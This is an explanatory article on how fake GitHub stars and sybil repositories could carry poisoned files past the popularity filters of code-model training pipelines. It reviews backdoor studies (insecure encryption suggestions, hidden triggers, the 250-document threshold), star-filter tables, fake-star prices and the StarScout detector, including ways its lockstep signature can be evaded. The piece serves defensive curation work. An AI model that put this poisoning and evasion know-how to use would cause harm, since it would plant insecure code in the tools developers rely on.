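# Fake stars, sybil repositories and the gaming of quality filters for code training data

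## How public code becomes training data, and what a poisoner needs

Language models that write computer programs learn from existing programs, many of them in public repositories on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. There is far too much code for anyone to read, so the people who assemble training datasets (curators) filter it using rough indicators of quality, such as how many users have endorsed a project with a star, whether a file's lines have a plausible length, or how a small model scores it. These indicators depend on material that strangers publish and can manipulate. Some people buy fake stars, which reflect no real interest in a project. Someone could also set up sybil repositories, a group of projects that look independent but that one actor secretly runs. These tactics could get harmful code past a quality filter and into a model's training data.

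### Repositories, stars and accounts

GitHub's glossary compares a repository to a project folder that also stores each file's revision history. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved change to one or more files with a record of who made it and when. Anyone can open a personal account, and the free plan allows unlimited public repositories. Users can star a project they like or want to find again, and the glossary describes stars as a way to rank projects by popularity. A fork is a copy of someone else's repository in the user's own account, and GitHub records that it derives from the original.

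A star count does not show whether a thousand stars came from a thousand people or from sybil accounts, which look like independent users but are secretly run by one actor. A few hundred sybil repositories would not stand out by their number either, because GitHub normally gains that many in a minute or two. The news site heise online reported in *GitHub* that by October 2025 the platform had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, with 230 new repositories appearing every minute.

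### From repository to dataset

A curation pipeline turns public code into a dataset, starting from a list of repository names. For the first version of The Stack, an open dataset of source code, the curators took 220.92 million repository names from an archive of public GitHub events between January 2015 and March 2022, according to the dataset card for *the stack dedup*. Only 137.36 million of those repositories were public.

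The curators then download the code. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the latest version, covers 224 million repositories, each as a snapshot of the newest commit on its default branch. The crawler skipped the content of binary files and of files above 5 megabytes, and the curators also left out text in which their software detected no language. The dataset lists 43.9 billion files, 28.3 billion of them without their content. It also gives each repository's stars, forks, number of commits and creation date.

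Curators use such metadata to decide which repositories to include. A popularity threshold sets a minimum for stars, forks or similar counts. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a report on pretraining a language model, uses a minimum of 10 stars. Curators also filter by licence; The Stack v3, for example, excludes files with a non-permissive one.

People copy code between projects all the time, so the next job is to remove repeats. Exact copies are easy to find. Near-deduplication groups files that are almost the same and keeps only one or some of each group, usually with the help of MinHash, a method for estimating how much two files overlap without comparing them in full. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (words and symbols, roughly) and measured overlap by Jaccard similarity:

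J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Pairs at 0.7 or above went into the same group, and a tie-break rule determined which file in each group was kept. In the training version of The Stack v3, the first criterion was the star count.

Rule-based filters apply fixed tests to a file's text. *MidTool* (2026), which describes training data for models that use software tools, tests the number of lines, average and maximum line length, and share of alphabetic characters, with rules adapted from StarCoder, an open code model. Many teams add a quality classifier, a model trained to score files so that the curator can drop the low-scoring ones. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) classifier builds on a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the team counted scores above 6 as high quality and scores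 between 2.5 and 6 as medium. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes three models for each programming language, which assess a file's role, algorithmic relevance and code quality.

Finally, the curator trains on the dataset, releases it, or does both. Releases matter because teams reuse each other's data and filters. The raw code in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* came mainly from The Stack v2 and a large extraction from GitHub. *daVinci-LLM* combines its own crawl with a corpus that Nvidia had released, and the real-world code in both went through the filters of OpenCoder, another code-model project. A file that gets into a widely reused corpus can reach models whose makers never crawled it, and a weakness in a shared filter affects every project that uses it.

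### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. A poisoned file is one published for this purpose. The aim is often a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present.

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a model that suggests code as a programmer types. The attack made the model recommend ECB, an outdated mode of the standard AES cipher, in the files of one small project. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks come out identical and reveal patterns. Before the attack, the model suggested ECB in that project with a probability of 3.8%, and CBC, a different mode, with 91.7%. After the attack, the probability of ECB was 100%. In files from other projects it fell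 from 5.2% to 0.7%, and the model's general accuracy dropped by only a point, to 91.6%. The trigger was a pattern of blank lines and comment marks typical of the targeted project's files, so anyone who tested the model on ordinary code would have noticed little wrong.

Those figures come from the stronger of the paper's two attacks, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on their own files. The other attack was data poisoning, in which the attacker can only leave files where the training process will pick them up.

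A trigger can also be artificial. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a defect detector that recognises insecure code unless it contains a particular meaningless variable declaration. Poisoning 2% of the training data gave an average attack success rate of 98.3% across this task and two others. This type of attack is useful only to someone who can get the trigger into the model's input. The encryption attack doesn't require this, because the programmer unknowingly supplies the trigger.

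### The attacker, and how malware differs

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can publish repositories, run many accounts, and read whatever curators have published about their pipelines. They cannot edit the pipeline, choose the training settings or alter the finished model, and they have not broken into anyone else's account. Schuster and colleagues also considered an attacker who already owns a popular repository and adds bad files to it, which a popularity check would not catch because the popularity is real.

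Poisoning training data is different from spreading malware through GitHub. A malware repository succeeds when a person downloads something from it and runs it, and stars help by reassuring that person. A poisoned file only needs a crawler to collect it and the pipeline to keep it. The code does not even have to work. Schuster and colleagues kept their files syntactically correct, since broken syntax is easy to detect, but let the programs themselves break because the files "never need to execute".

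A documented malware campaign can show that someone obtained fake stars and kept a bad repository online for a time, which is relevant to a curator, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model. If the criminals hide their program in a compiled binary, a crawler like the one behind The Stack v3 skips it, and even thousands of fake stars on the repository won't put the harmful part into a corpus. A line of code that selects ECB, an insecure encryption mode, is different because it is legal and it works. A virus scanner wouldn't normally flag it, and it infects no computer whose owner might complain. When GitHub removes a malicious repository, the campaign loses its download page, but a dataset snapshot from the week before still contains the repository's text.

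### What a poisoned file has to survive

For a poisoned file to have its effect, several things must happen in turn:

1. A crawler collects it. The repository has to be on the curator's list and public on the day of the download, and the file has to be text of an acceptable size.
2. The metadata rules admit the repository, which may require a certain number of stars or a suitable licence.
3. The file survives deduplication, either because nothing else resembles it or because it wins the tie-break in its group.
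4. It passes the rule-based filters and, where there is a quality classifier, scores high enough.
5. Enough other poisoned files get through with it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents sufficed, and 100 did not, to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish on a trigger, though that experiment used general text and a crude backdoor.

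It is tempting to estimate a pass rate for each stage (the share of a given kind of file that it keeps) and multiply the rates. That is valid only if each rate is conditional on the stages before it:

P(kept) = P(crawled) × P(admitted | crawled) × P(survives deduplication | admitted) × P(passes filters | survives deduplication)

The bar means "given that", and it matters here because the stages share signals. For instance, stars can count toward both the threshold and the deduplication tie-break, so files from a fake project with enough stars to pass the threshold should survive deduplication more often than the average file.

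Deduplication and content filters, by contrast, place conflicting demands on a poisoner. The easiest way to make a file look like good code is to start from good code, as Schuster and colleagues did by inserting lines into files from popular repositories. If a 10-token line is inserted into a 1,000-token file and no run of five tokens repeats, the two versions share 992 of 1,010 distinct runs. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.98, far above the 0.7 threshold used for The Stack v3. The altered copy will probably pass the content filters, as the original would, but deduplication will keep it only if it wins the tie-break against the original. A file written from scratch avoids that competition but doesn't inherit the quality of existing code. The conflict did not arise in the 2020 experiment, where the poisoning set held up to three versions of the same file, which a near-deduplication step would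 probably have grouped.

The order of the stages also changes the outcome. *UltraData-Code* deduplicates before its learned models score anything, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* puts deduplication last. Suppose a poisoned copy would win the tie-break because it has more stars than the clean original, but the classifier would reject it. If deduplication runs first, it removes the original, the classifier then rejects the copy, and the dataset loses the file. The original stays if scoring runs first, because the classifier rejects the copy before the tie-break.

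Files from one repository are admitted or rejected together. Suppose an attacker needs 250 files in the corpus and publishes 500, each with a 40% chance of admission. If the files are in 500 unrelated repositories, about 200 will get in, and the chance of reaching 250 is a few in a million. If they are all in one repository, the chance of reaching 250 is 40%. The average pass rate is the same in both cases, so a curator who looks only at averages would miss the difference. Sybil repositories built to one pattern probably fall in between, because whatever gets one admitted will tend to work for the rest.

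An attacker may also learn from one attempt to the next. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could probe a model to find out whether it had trained on a given repository. For The Stack, checking is simpler because Hugging Face offers a public lookup where developers can find their code and ask for its removal. A poisoner could presumably use the same lookup to see which repositories were included.

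### Where the argument about stars comes from

Schuster and colleagues argued in 2020 that attackers could fake the popularity counts used to select training data for code completion. They observed that the corpora typically consisted of repositories with many stars, and that 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories in the archive they used. Because any user can star any project, sybil accounts could push a repository up the ranking. They could inflate forks, watchers and followers in the same way, and several online services already claimed to sell all three.

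Li and colleagues took up the scenario in 2022. In their version, an attacker uses sybil accounts to make a poisoned repository look popular, and practitioners then crawl repositories with, for example, more than 600 stars. In 2020, that figure was roughly the cutoff for the top 5,000 repositories in one language. Li and colleagues used it as an example of a threshold that a curator might set.

Both teams state this as an assumption, and neither tried it on a live pipeline. Schuster and colleagues took the 3,400 top-starred repositories that passed a file-size filter, trained on 2,800 of them and added the poisoned files themselves. Li and colleagues also poisoned their training data directly. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying how a model behaves after poisoning, and researchers still take it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted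 a backdoor during pretraining that survived the later, clean stages of training, but they too assumed that the poisoned documents would enter the corpus. Whether a particular pipeline would admit them has to be inferred from its published rules.

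## Finding where a pipeline relies on popularity

When a dataset paper uses star counts, the rule usually gets only half a sentence in the description of data collection, and the same paper may have a much stricter rule for some data than for ordinary files. To find out what fake stars could change in a corpus, a curator has to go through the paper source by source and note every point where star or fork counts affect what is kept.

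### How to read a dataset paper

The best place to start is the table of data sources and sizes that most papers include, because a rule that the text states once may apply to a single row. The ten-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM*, for example, covers the code that the team itself crawled from GitHub, about 187 billion tokens. The next row is 220 billion tokens of GitHub code from Nvidia's corpus, for which the report gives no star rule. So only 46% of the real-world repository code in the pool is known to have passed a star test. A repository that failed the test in the team's own crawl could still have come in with Nvidia's data.

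Searching the text for "star" and "fork" finds most popularity rules, but it can miss some because writers also use phrases like "high-quality repositories" when they mean popular ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of 8-billion-parameter code models, uses that phrase in two senses. For training on commits, a high-quality repository has at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance activity. For training on long documents, it is one whose files got a high average score from a quality classifier, with no mention of stars.

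When a paper doesn't mention a popularity rule, it is safer to record "none stated" than "none". *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. The paper lists its filters in detail, and none uses stars. But it describes the raw material only as a crawl of public pull requests from 274,000 repositories, a tiny part of GitHub. The repositories were presumably selected somehow, and popularity may have played a part.

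It also helps to note when the team collected the counts. *UltraData-Code* has a July 2025 cutoff for its metadata on about 192 million repositories, but an October cutoff for downloading the code. Anyone filtering that archive by stars could be judging code from October by a count from July, and the owner may have changed the code in between.

### Thresholds, rankings and counts passed on

Some teams use popularity as a threshold and some as a ranking. Others only record the counts and pass them on with the data.

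A paper that uses a star threshold usually states the number, so an attacker knows how many stars a repository needs. Admitting one repository also has no effect on the chances of the next. A user can star each repository only once but can star any number of them, so ten sybil accounts could in principle get any number of sybil repositories past a ten-star threshold. Ten accounts that had all starred the same few hundred obscure projects would look odd to anyone who checked who gave the stars, but passing a threshold depends only on the total.

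The thresholds in recent training data are mostly low. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prepared tasks for training software agents, which are models that do programming jobs by reading files, editing them and running tests. They required five stars as a "proxy for community validation and project maturity", though five stars is weak evidence of either. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a recipe from Nvidia, took pull requests only from repositories with at least ten stars. The commit rule in *Seed-Coder* is stricter and combines several counts. A repository's owner can make the commits alone, but stars and forks have to come from other accounts. To meet the hundred-day requirement, an attacker would mainly have to wait.

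With a ranking, the curator sorts repositories by stars and keeps the top N. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), another project on training software agents, used a ranking for its general data, taking pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred repositories in any language. For its Python data, it used a threshold, drawing on public repositories with at least five stars. The ranking's cutoff is the star count of the 10,000th repository, so it is harder to predict than a published threshold and rises if many people inflate their counts. Because the number of places is fixed, each fake project that gets in also displaces a real one.

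Getting into the top 10,000 must take far more than five stars, but repositories there also contribute more tokens on average. The general part has 26.7 billion tokens, or about 2.7 million per repository, while the Python part has 41.9 billion tokens from roughly 740,000 repositories, or about 57,000 each. This 47-fold difference reflects how active the most popular projects are, and a fake project would have to produce its own pull requests to contribute as much.

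The Stack v3 is the main example of a dataset that passes on popularity counts for others to use. Hugging Face built its list of repositories to crawl from GH Archive, a record of public GitHub events, and Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025. The full corpus holds 113.7 terabytes of code in 770 languages. The version prepared for training holds 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories.

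The crawler's only popularity rule was to skip forks with fewer than five stars. Other repositories needed no stars, and sample rows on the dataset's page include projects with zero stars and zero forks, such as a navigation-bar exercise with five commits. If someone uploads a copy of a project as a new repository, GitHub does not record it as a fork, so the five-star rule would not apply to it.

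The Stack v3 uses stars only to break ties between near-duplicates, but it publishes the counts, so anyone who builds on it can set their own threshold. The counts date from the crawl. If GitHub later removes fake stars, the dataset will still show the inflated number, so a curator who filters by stars should also look up the current count.

The highest popularity thresholds appear in data designed for testing models. *PR4Code* (2026) is a set of pull requests from Java and Python repositories with more than 500 stars. It uses recent pull requests so that several existing models were unlikely to have trained on them. *SWE-Compass* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, required at least 500 stars and more than 200 forks, along with recent maintenance, three contributors and working tests. A strict rule like this keeps a small test set presentable, but it isn't evidence that the people who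 trained the tested models filtered their data as strictly.

| Source | Part of the data | Popularity rule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seed-Coder* | Ordinary code files | None stated | About 1 trillion unique tokens |
| *Seed-Coder* | Commits | At least 100 stars and 10 forks | 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories; about 100 billion tokens |
| *daVinci-LLM* | Own GitHub crawl | At least 10 stars | 187 billion tokens |
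| *daVinci-LLM* | GitHub code reused from Nvidia | None stated | 220 billion tokens |
| Hugging Face, The Stack v3 | Repositories that are not forks | None to enter | 173 million repositories in the training version, including forks |
| Hugging Face, The Stack v3 | Forks | At least 5 stars | Included in the row above |
| *UltraData-Code* | Repository archive | None stated; stars recorded | About 192 million repositories |
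| Singhal and colleagues | Pull requests | At least 10 stars | 12.1 million pull requests; 217 billion tokens |
| Singhal and colleagues | Whole repositories | None stated | 104 billion tokens |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Pull requests, all languages | Top 10,000 by stars | 4 million pull requests; 26.7 billion tokens |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Pull requests, Python | At least 5 stars | 6 million pull requests; 41.9 billion tokens |
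| Zhu and colleagues | Pull requests | None stated | 2 million pull requests from 45,267 repositories; 17.7 billion tokens |
| Fu and colleagues | Agent-training tasks, Python | At least 5 stars | 45,320 tasks from 12,800 repositories |
| *PR4Code* | Recent pull requests, Java and Python | More than 500 stars | 1,055 repositories |
| *SWE-Compass* | Repositories for test tasks | At least 500 stars and more than 200 forks | Ten programming languages |

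The table covers only teams that publish their rules, and the makers of the most widely used models mostly don't. *Seed-Coder* notes that the leading proprietary models come with very little information about their training data. According to *daVinci-LLM*, even companies that release model weights, such as the makers of Llama and Qwen, leave much of the data composition and mixing ratios undisclosed. Singhal and colleagues make a similar complaint about reports on midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. One of their examples is GLM-5, whose makers report using roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests but do not give the details of the recipe, so it is unclear whether a star threshold applied to those pairs.

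### The SantaCoder experiment

Curators who set a star threshold usually do so for quality, on the assumption that popular projects contain better code. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested that assumption directly. They worked in BigCode, an open collaboration on code models, and started from 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack. They had already removed near-duplicates and files with implausible line lengths. On this baseline they trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They then trained further models of the same size, each with one additional filter:

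- only files from repositories with at least five stars
- only files in which comments make up between 1% and 80% of the text
- stricter removal of near-duplicates
- removal of files with unusually few characters per token, which tend to be of poor quality.

Every model trained on 118 billion tokens. The researchers then had the models write short functions from descriptions in two standard problem sets, HumanEval and MBPP, and checked the results with hidden tests. The function-writing scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts would be correct. In a separate test, the models had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly. Each cell gives the baseline's score first and the star-filtered model's second.

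| Language | Code left after the star filter | HumanEval | MBPP | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 26.6 of 75.6 GB | 36 → 31 | 67 → 63 | 42 → 37 |
| Java | 35.8 of 110 GB | 35 → 30 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 54 |
| JavaScript | 20.8 of 82.7 GB | 33 → 30 | 64 → 59 | 61 → 57 |

The star filter lowered every score, while the other three had small or mixed effects. It also removed far more data than the others, cutting the total across the three languages from 268 gigabytes to 83, a loss of 69%. The comment filter and the stricter deduplication each removed about 20%, and the fourth filter about 5%. The model may therefore have done worse because it had less to learn from.

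Since all the models trained for equally long, the star-filtered model went through its data about 3.2 times as often as the baseline. If a token averages three to four characters, it made four to six passes over the same files, while the baseline made one or two. That much repetition might well do some harm.

Ben Allal and colleagues answered the objection about dataset size with the learning curve on Python problems, where the star-filtered model fell behind early in training. This is a good argument because neither model has repeated its files at that stage, so dataset size hardly matters and the gap has to come from what is in the files. The language mix does not explain the result either, since Python's share of the data rose from 28% to 32% under the star filter and the Python scores still fell.

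Volume alone therefore does not explain the drop, but it may explain part of the final gap. Training a model on a random 31% of the baseline data would settle this, but the report includes no such model. The published tables also give only one result per filter, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The star-filtered model did better than the baseline at writing short descriptions of Python functions, scoring 18.04 against 17.67 for similarity to the human-written text. The researchers attribute this to the larger share of Python.

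The drop may have occurred because popular repositories contain large frameworks and applications, while the test problems resemble the small, self-contained exercises that people upload and nobody stars. Nobody tested this explanation. If it is right, the result depends heavily on the test, and a five-star rule might do no harm, or even help, when the aim is a model that can navigate a large project.

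### What later curators did

Ben Allal and colleagues left the star filter out of the final SantaCoder model and kept the comment filter and the stricter deduplication. The Stack v3, whose five credited creators include Ben Allal and von Werra from the SantaCoder team, also has no star threshold for repositories that are not forks. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the pull-request filters of StarCoder2, BigCode's later code model, as a baseline, and their description of those filters has no star rule either.

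Other teams kept or brought back a low star threshold and give brief reasons for it. *daVinci-LLM* refers to "demonstrated community adoption", and *daVinci-Dev* presents five stars as a balance between diversity and quality. Singhal and colleagues report many comparisons behind their recipe, but those they list cover choices such as the learning rate, the share of agent transcripts and the amount of old data to replay, and do not include the ten-star rule.

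The 2023 result concerns single files, small models and short functions, so these teams are not necessarily ignoring it. A threshold for pull requests could be useful because it favours projects in which somebody reviews the changes, a benefit the 2023 experiment could not have detected. But after that result, curators who want a star threshold for ordinary files should have to show that it helps. They should train one small model with the threshold, one without it, and one on a random subset of the same size as the filtered data, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

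A low star threshold seems to offer little protection against poisoning for the amount of data it removes. In the SantaCoder data, a five-star minimum removed 69% of the code, and an attacker could meet it with five accounts. Ben Allal and colleagues found that raising the minimum to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data. Most of the loss comes with the first few stars, because more than 40% of the files had none. A team that already requires five stars would therefore lose little more data by requiring ten, which would double the number of accounts an attacker needs, though ten is still a small number.

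### Where fake stars would make a difference

If a pipeline has no popularity threshold, an attacker can get code into the dataset without fake stars. This is true of the non-fork repositories in The Stack v3 and apparently of the ordinary files in *Seed-Coder*, which make up the great majority of its GitHub code. Detecting fake stars would protect little in these cases except the choice between duplicates, so the curator has to rely on checking the content and the accounts behind it.

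Fake stars matter most for the smaller subsets that teams select more strictly and then give a large share of some training stage. The clearest case is the pull requests that Singhal and colleagues collected, to which the ten-star rule applies. They make up 40.8% of the midtraining blend, and in the longest run the model trained on 95% of their volume. That run also reused about 5% of a pool of roughly 2 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining data. A document among the pull requests was therefore about 19 times as likely to be used in midtraining as one in the older pool, though the model may already have trained on the older document during pretraining.

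The commits in *Seed-Coder* are a milder case because they enter only in the last trillion of 6 trillion training tokens. If training used each commit once, commits would make up about 10% of the tokens in that last phase and less than 2% of the total. *Seed-Coder* does not give the actual proportions.

The 250 documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues would be about 0.002% of 12.1 million pull requests. Nobody has shown that the same number would work with pull requests, or with a subtler aim such as insecure code. But the comparison suggests that a subset is not safe merely because it contains millions of documents.

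These subsets also usually have requirements besides stars. For the tasks that Fu and colleagues built, the software has to install and run, and its tests must fail before the fix and pass after it. From roughly 9,000 of the 45,320 tasks, the team obtained about 13,000 recorded solutions for training. An attacker who wanted to be included would need a working project with a believable bug, which would be harder to produce than five stars.

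A star rule does not screen everyone who writes in a pull request, because the stars belong to the repository and the text often comes from other people. The general part of *daVinci-Dev* includes developers' comments and reviews, and Singhal and colleagues include review discussions where they are available. Outsiders can often comment on a popular project's pull requests, so someone with no stars might get text into the corpus because the project has enough. This is an inference from the published data formats, and no source here reports that anyone has done it. Curators of pull request data should record who wrote each part of a document as well as which repository it came from.

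## Judging whether a star count is real

How well a star threshold works depends on what fake stars cost and how reliably anyone can spot them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) examines both. It describes a market in which merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, through their own websites, messaging apps and shopping platforms such as Taobao. Some users instead join exchange groups whose members star each other's repositories. Companies have also offered gifts for stars, as the makers of the OceanBase database did in 2021.

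GitHub's acceptable use policies ban automated starring, secondary markets for inauthentic activity, and engagement in return for gifts, tokens or credits. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts at its discretion, but enforcement is uneven. He et al. found one phishing repository that had lost almost all of its 149 fake stars but was still online, and another that still had 175 of its 197 after a year.

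### What it costs to meet a threshold

In July 2024, He and colleagues listed seven merchants found through Google. They charged $0.10 to $1.62 a star, set minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars, and promised delivery times from instant to 30 days. At those prices, meeting a 100-star threshold cost between $10 and $162. Saxena repeats a more recent low of $0.06 a star, which would lower the minimum to $6. A ten-star threshold cost at least $2.40, because the smallest order on the list was 20 stars at $0.12 each.

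Those are advertised prices, but at least one merchant delivered the stars it sold. In a field experiment, Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought 50 stars for each of 25 new Python projects in May 2023. They also asked acquaintances to star these projects and 75 others. After nine days, the median project with bought stars was 69 stars ahead of the untreated projects, and the median project with only the acquaintances' stars was 19 ahead, a difference equal to the 50 stars bought. The merchant spread the delivery over a few days, but all the accounts were created around 20 April, about three weeks before the order.

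Stars are only part of an attacker's cost. The commit rule in *Seed-Coder*, for example, also requires forks and a history of activity. Forks may be for sale too, since He and colleagues found that one group, 7% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns, forked almost as often as it starred. An attacker also has to buy stars for each repository. Getting 250 repositories above a 100-star threshold would cost $2,500 to $40,500, although one repository can hold hundreds of poisoned files.

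Bought stars don't seem to attract many real ones, so the attacker has to pay for nearly the whole count. Shen and Sood found no effect on downloads, forks, pull requests or later stars, though with only 25 projects they could have missed a small one. In monthly data, Hao He and colleagues found that a 1% rise in a repository's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative.

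List prices for stars don't include the time an attacker spends running sybil accounts or a member spends taking part in an exchange group. They also leave out the risk that GitHub removes the stars before the curator reads the count.

### How StarScout looks for fake stars

Hao He and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GH Archive's event records from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns that a merchant selling fake stars would find hard to avoid. The merchant either uses new accounts only once or reuses accounts, which then keep starring the same repositories at about the same time.

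The low-activity signature flags throwaway accounts, which it defines as those that have starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing on GitHub, in that repository and on the same day. Many real people sign up, star something and never come back, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars.

The lockstep signature covers the reused accounts. Take a group of accounts U and a group of repositories R, and write |U| and |R| for the number of members in each. The groups are in lockstep if

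|U| ≥ n and |R| ≥ m, and for every repository r in R there is a time t such that at least ρn accounts in U starred r between t and t + Δt.

StarScout uses n = 50 accounts, m = 10 repositories, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days. Each repository in the group therefore needs stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day window, which can be different for each repository.

The definition compares the 25 accounts with the minimum group size, n, rather than the group's actual size, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. Taken literally, it would cover ten unrelated projects that each gained 25 stars in a month, because their 250 stargazers could form one group. StarScout flagged far too few repositories to have applied the definition this way. Requiring stars from half of the group's actual members would exclude such cases.

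To illustrate the signature, suppose n = 4 accounts, m = 3 repositories, ρ = 0.75 and Δt = 30 days, so each repository needs three accounts. The table gives the day each account starred each repository.

| Account | Repository W | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 41 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 44 | – | – |
| C | 5 | – | 93 | 120 |
| D | – | 47 | 95 | 170 |

Accounts A, B and C starred repository W within four days of each other. A, B and D starred X within a week, and A, C and D starred Y within six days. The four accounts and three repositories are therefore in lockstep. Z also has three stars from the group, but no two fall within 30 days of each other, so it is excluded. Only A starred all of W, X and Y, so a detector that required every account to star every repository would have missed the group.

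The limits are strict, however. If D had starred X on day 80, X would have had only two stars in any 30 days. Only two repositories would then qualify, one too few, and the whole group would escape detection. He and colleagues argue that merchants cannot spread their stars out much because they promise quick delivery. They also cite research showing that sellers of fake Facebook likes got past similar detectors by behaving more like ordinary users.

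StarScout uses CopyCatch, a search method that Facebook had deployed against fake likes, because checking every possible group among 326 million stars would take far too long. CopyCatch starts from one repository, then repeatedly adjusts the time window and looks for the largest group of accounts and repositories that fits. In the example, a search starting from W would find A, B and C. Their other stars lead to X and Y, which D starred in the same weeks, and adding D gives both repositories the required three accounts. CopyCatch can miss some groups because it improves one group step by step without considering all the alternatives. StarScout also searches the data in overlapping six-month periods, so it presumably misses a group that takes a year to reach its tenth repository.

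### Separating buyers from bystanders

A repository can receive fake stars without its owner having bought any. He and colleagues found small numbers of them on many very popular projects, probably because merchants' accounts star well-known repositories to look normal. In a final step, StarScout therefore keeps a repository only if it meets both of these conditions:

- in at least one month it gained more than 50 fake stars, and they made up more than half of its new stars
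- fake stars make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received.

Suppose a project with 20,000 stars gains 500 in a month, 300 of them fake. It meets the monthly condition, but the fake stars are only 1.5% of its total, so StarScout treats it as an incidental target and doesn't flag it. One malware repository in the study had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, so it clearly remained flagged.

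Before this step, StarScout had found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through the lockstep signature. Afterwards, 3.81 million stars remained, about 1.2% of all stars in the period. They came from 301,000 accounts and went to 18,617 repositories. People still quote an older figure from the first version of the study, He, Yang and colleagues' *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*.

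The share is much larger among repositories that were gaining stars quickly. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had fake-star campaigns, or 16.66% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. A curator who selected repositories for a recent burst of stars would have collected a much larger share of these projects than one who used total star counts, because the latter group also includes repositories that became popular earlier.

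Most of these campaigns seem to have promoted malware aimed at people. The names of deleted repositories often advertised cracked software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. Fake-star campaigns have continued since the period the data covers. In June 2026, Mascellino reported on cryptocurrency-stealing malware promoted with fake stars (*Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper*). In December, Antipov (2026) described a campaign against gamers that involved hundreds of thousands of stars (*Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*).

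### How accurate is StarScout?

He and colleagues checked how many fake-star repositories StarScout misses by using a list from the Stargazers Ghost Network, a malware operation that researchers had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories on the list, or 81%, and 76% of the 15,672 accounts. This is a good result for a method that uses only public events. But the test covered only one operation, and every repository on the list had more than 50 stars, so it doesn't show how well StarScout detects smaller orders of fake stars.

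Wrongly flagged repositories are harder to count, because nobody outside the market knows for certain which stars were bought. The researchers could have bought some themselves, but they did not want to fund the merchants. Instead, they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. They compared these with 10,000 random repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 users who had starred them.

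| Group | Repositories deleted | Accounts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.03% | 3.54% |
| Low-activity signature, before the final step | 14.38% | 19.19% |
| Low-activity signature, after it | 79.36% | 72.29% |
| Lockstep signature, before the final step | 82.03% | 23.03% |
| Lockstep signature, after it | 90.70% | 48.83% |
| Both signatures, before the final step | 70.05% | 18.77% |
| Both signatures, after it | 90.42% | 57.07% |

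A deletion rate of 90% against 5% is strong evidence that StarScout finds something abnormal. It is only indirect evidence of fake stars, because GitHub may have removed a repository for malware or copyright reasons, and an owner can delete one for any reason. For example, StarScout could wrongly flag a game cheat that attracted real stars from hundreds of teenagers with new accounts, and that repository could also be deleted.

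With one assumption, the deletion rates do give a lower limit on precision, the share of flagged repositories that really had campaigns. Let p be the precision, d the deletion rate among true cases and b the rate among false positives. Then

0.9042 = p × d + (1 − p) × b

If false positives are deleted at the same rate as ordinary repositories, b is 0.0503. Since d cannot exceed 1, p must be at least (0.9042 − 0.0503) / (1 − 0.0503), or about 90%. If false positives are deleted more often than ordinary repositories, as in the game-cheat example, the minimum for p is lower.

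Even a precision of 90% may not help a curator much, because a crawler can only download repositories that still exist. Of the 18,617 flagged repositories, 1,783 were still online. If d were 1, every true case would be gone, and all 1,783 would be false positives. The deletion figures cannot rule this out, but He and colleagues found some evidence against it by reading a sample of the remaining repositories. They excluded those that had trended on GitHub or belonged to a published software package, chose 299 of the rest at random, and classed 31% as spam or phishing. The others were mostly AI projects, tutorials, tools and blockchain software, and little besides the star pattern shows which of them had bought stars.

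A curator can still use the published list of flagged repositories to decide which ones to examine more closely. Excluding all 1,783 of them would remove only a tiny part of any large dataset. Publicly accusing their owners would require stronger evidence, which is why He and colleagues reported only clear cases of spam and phishing to GitHub.

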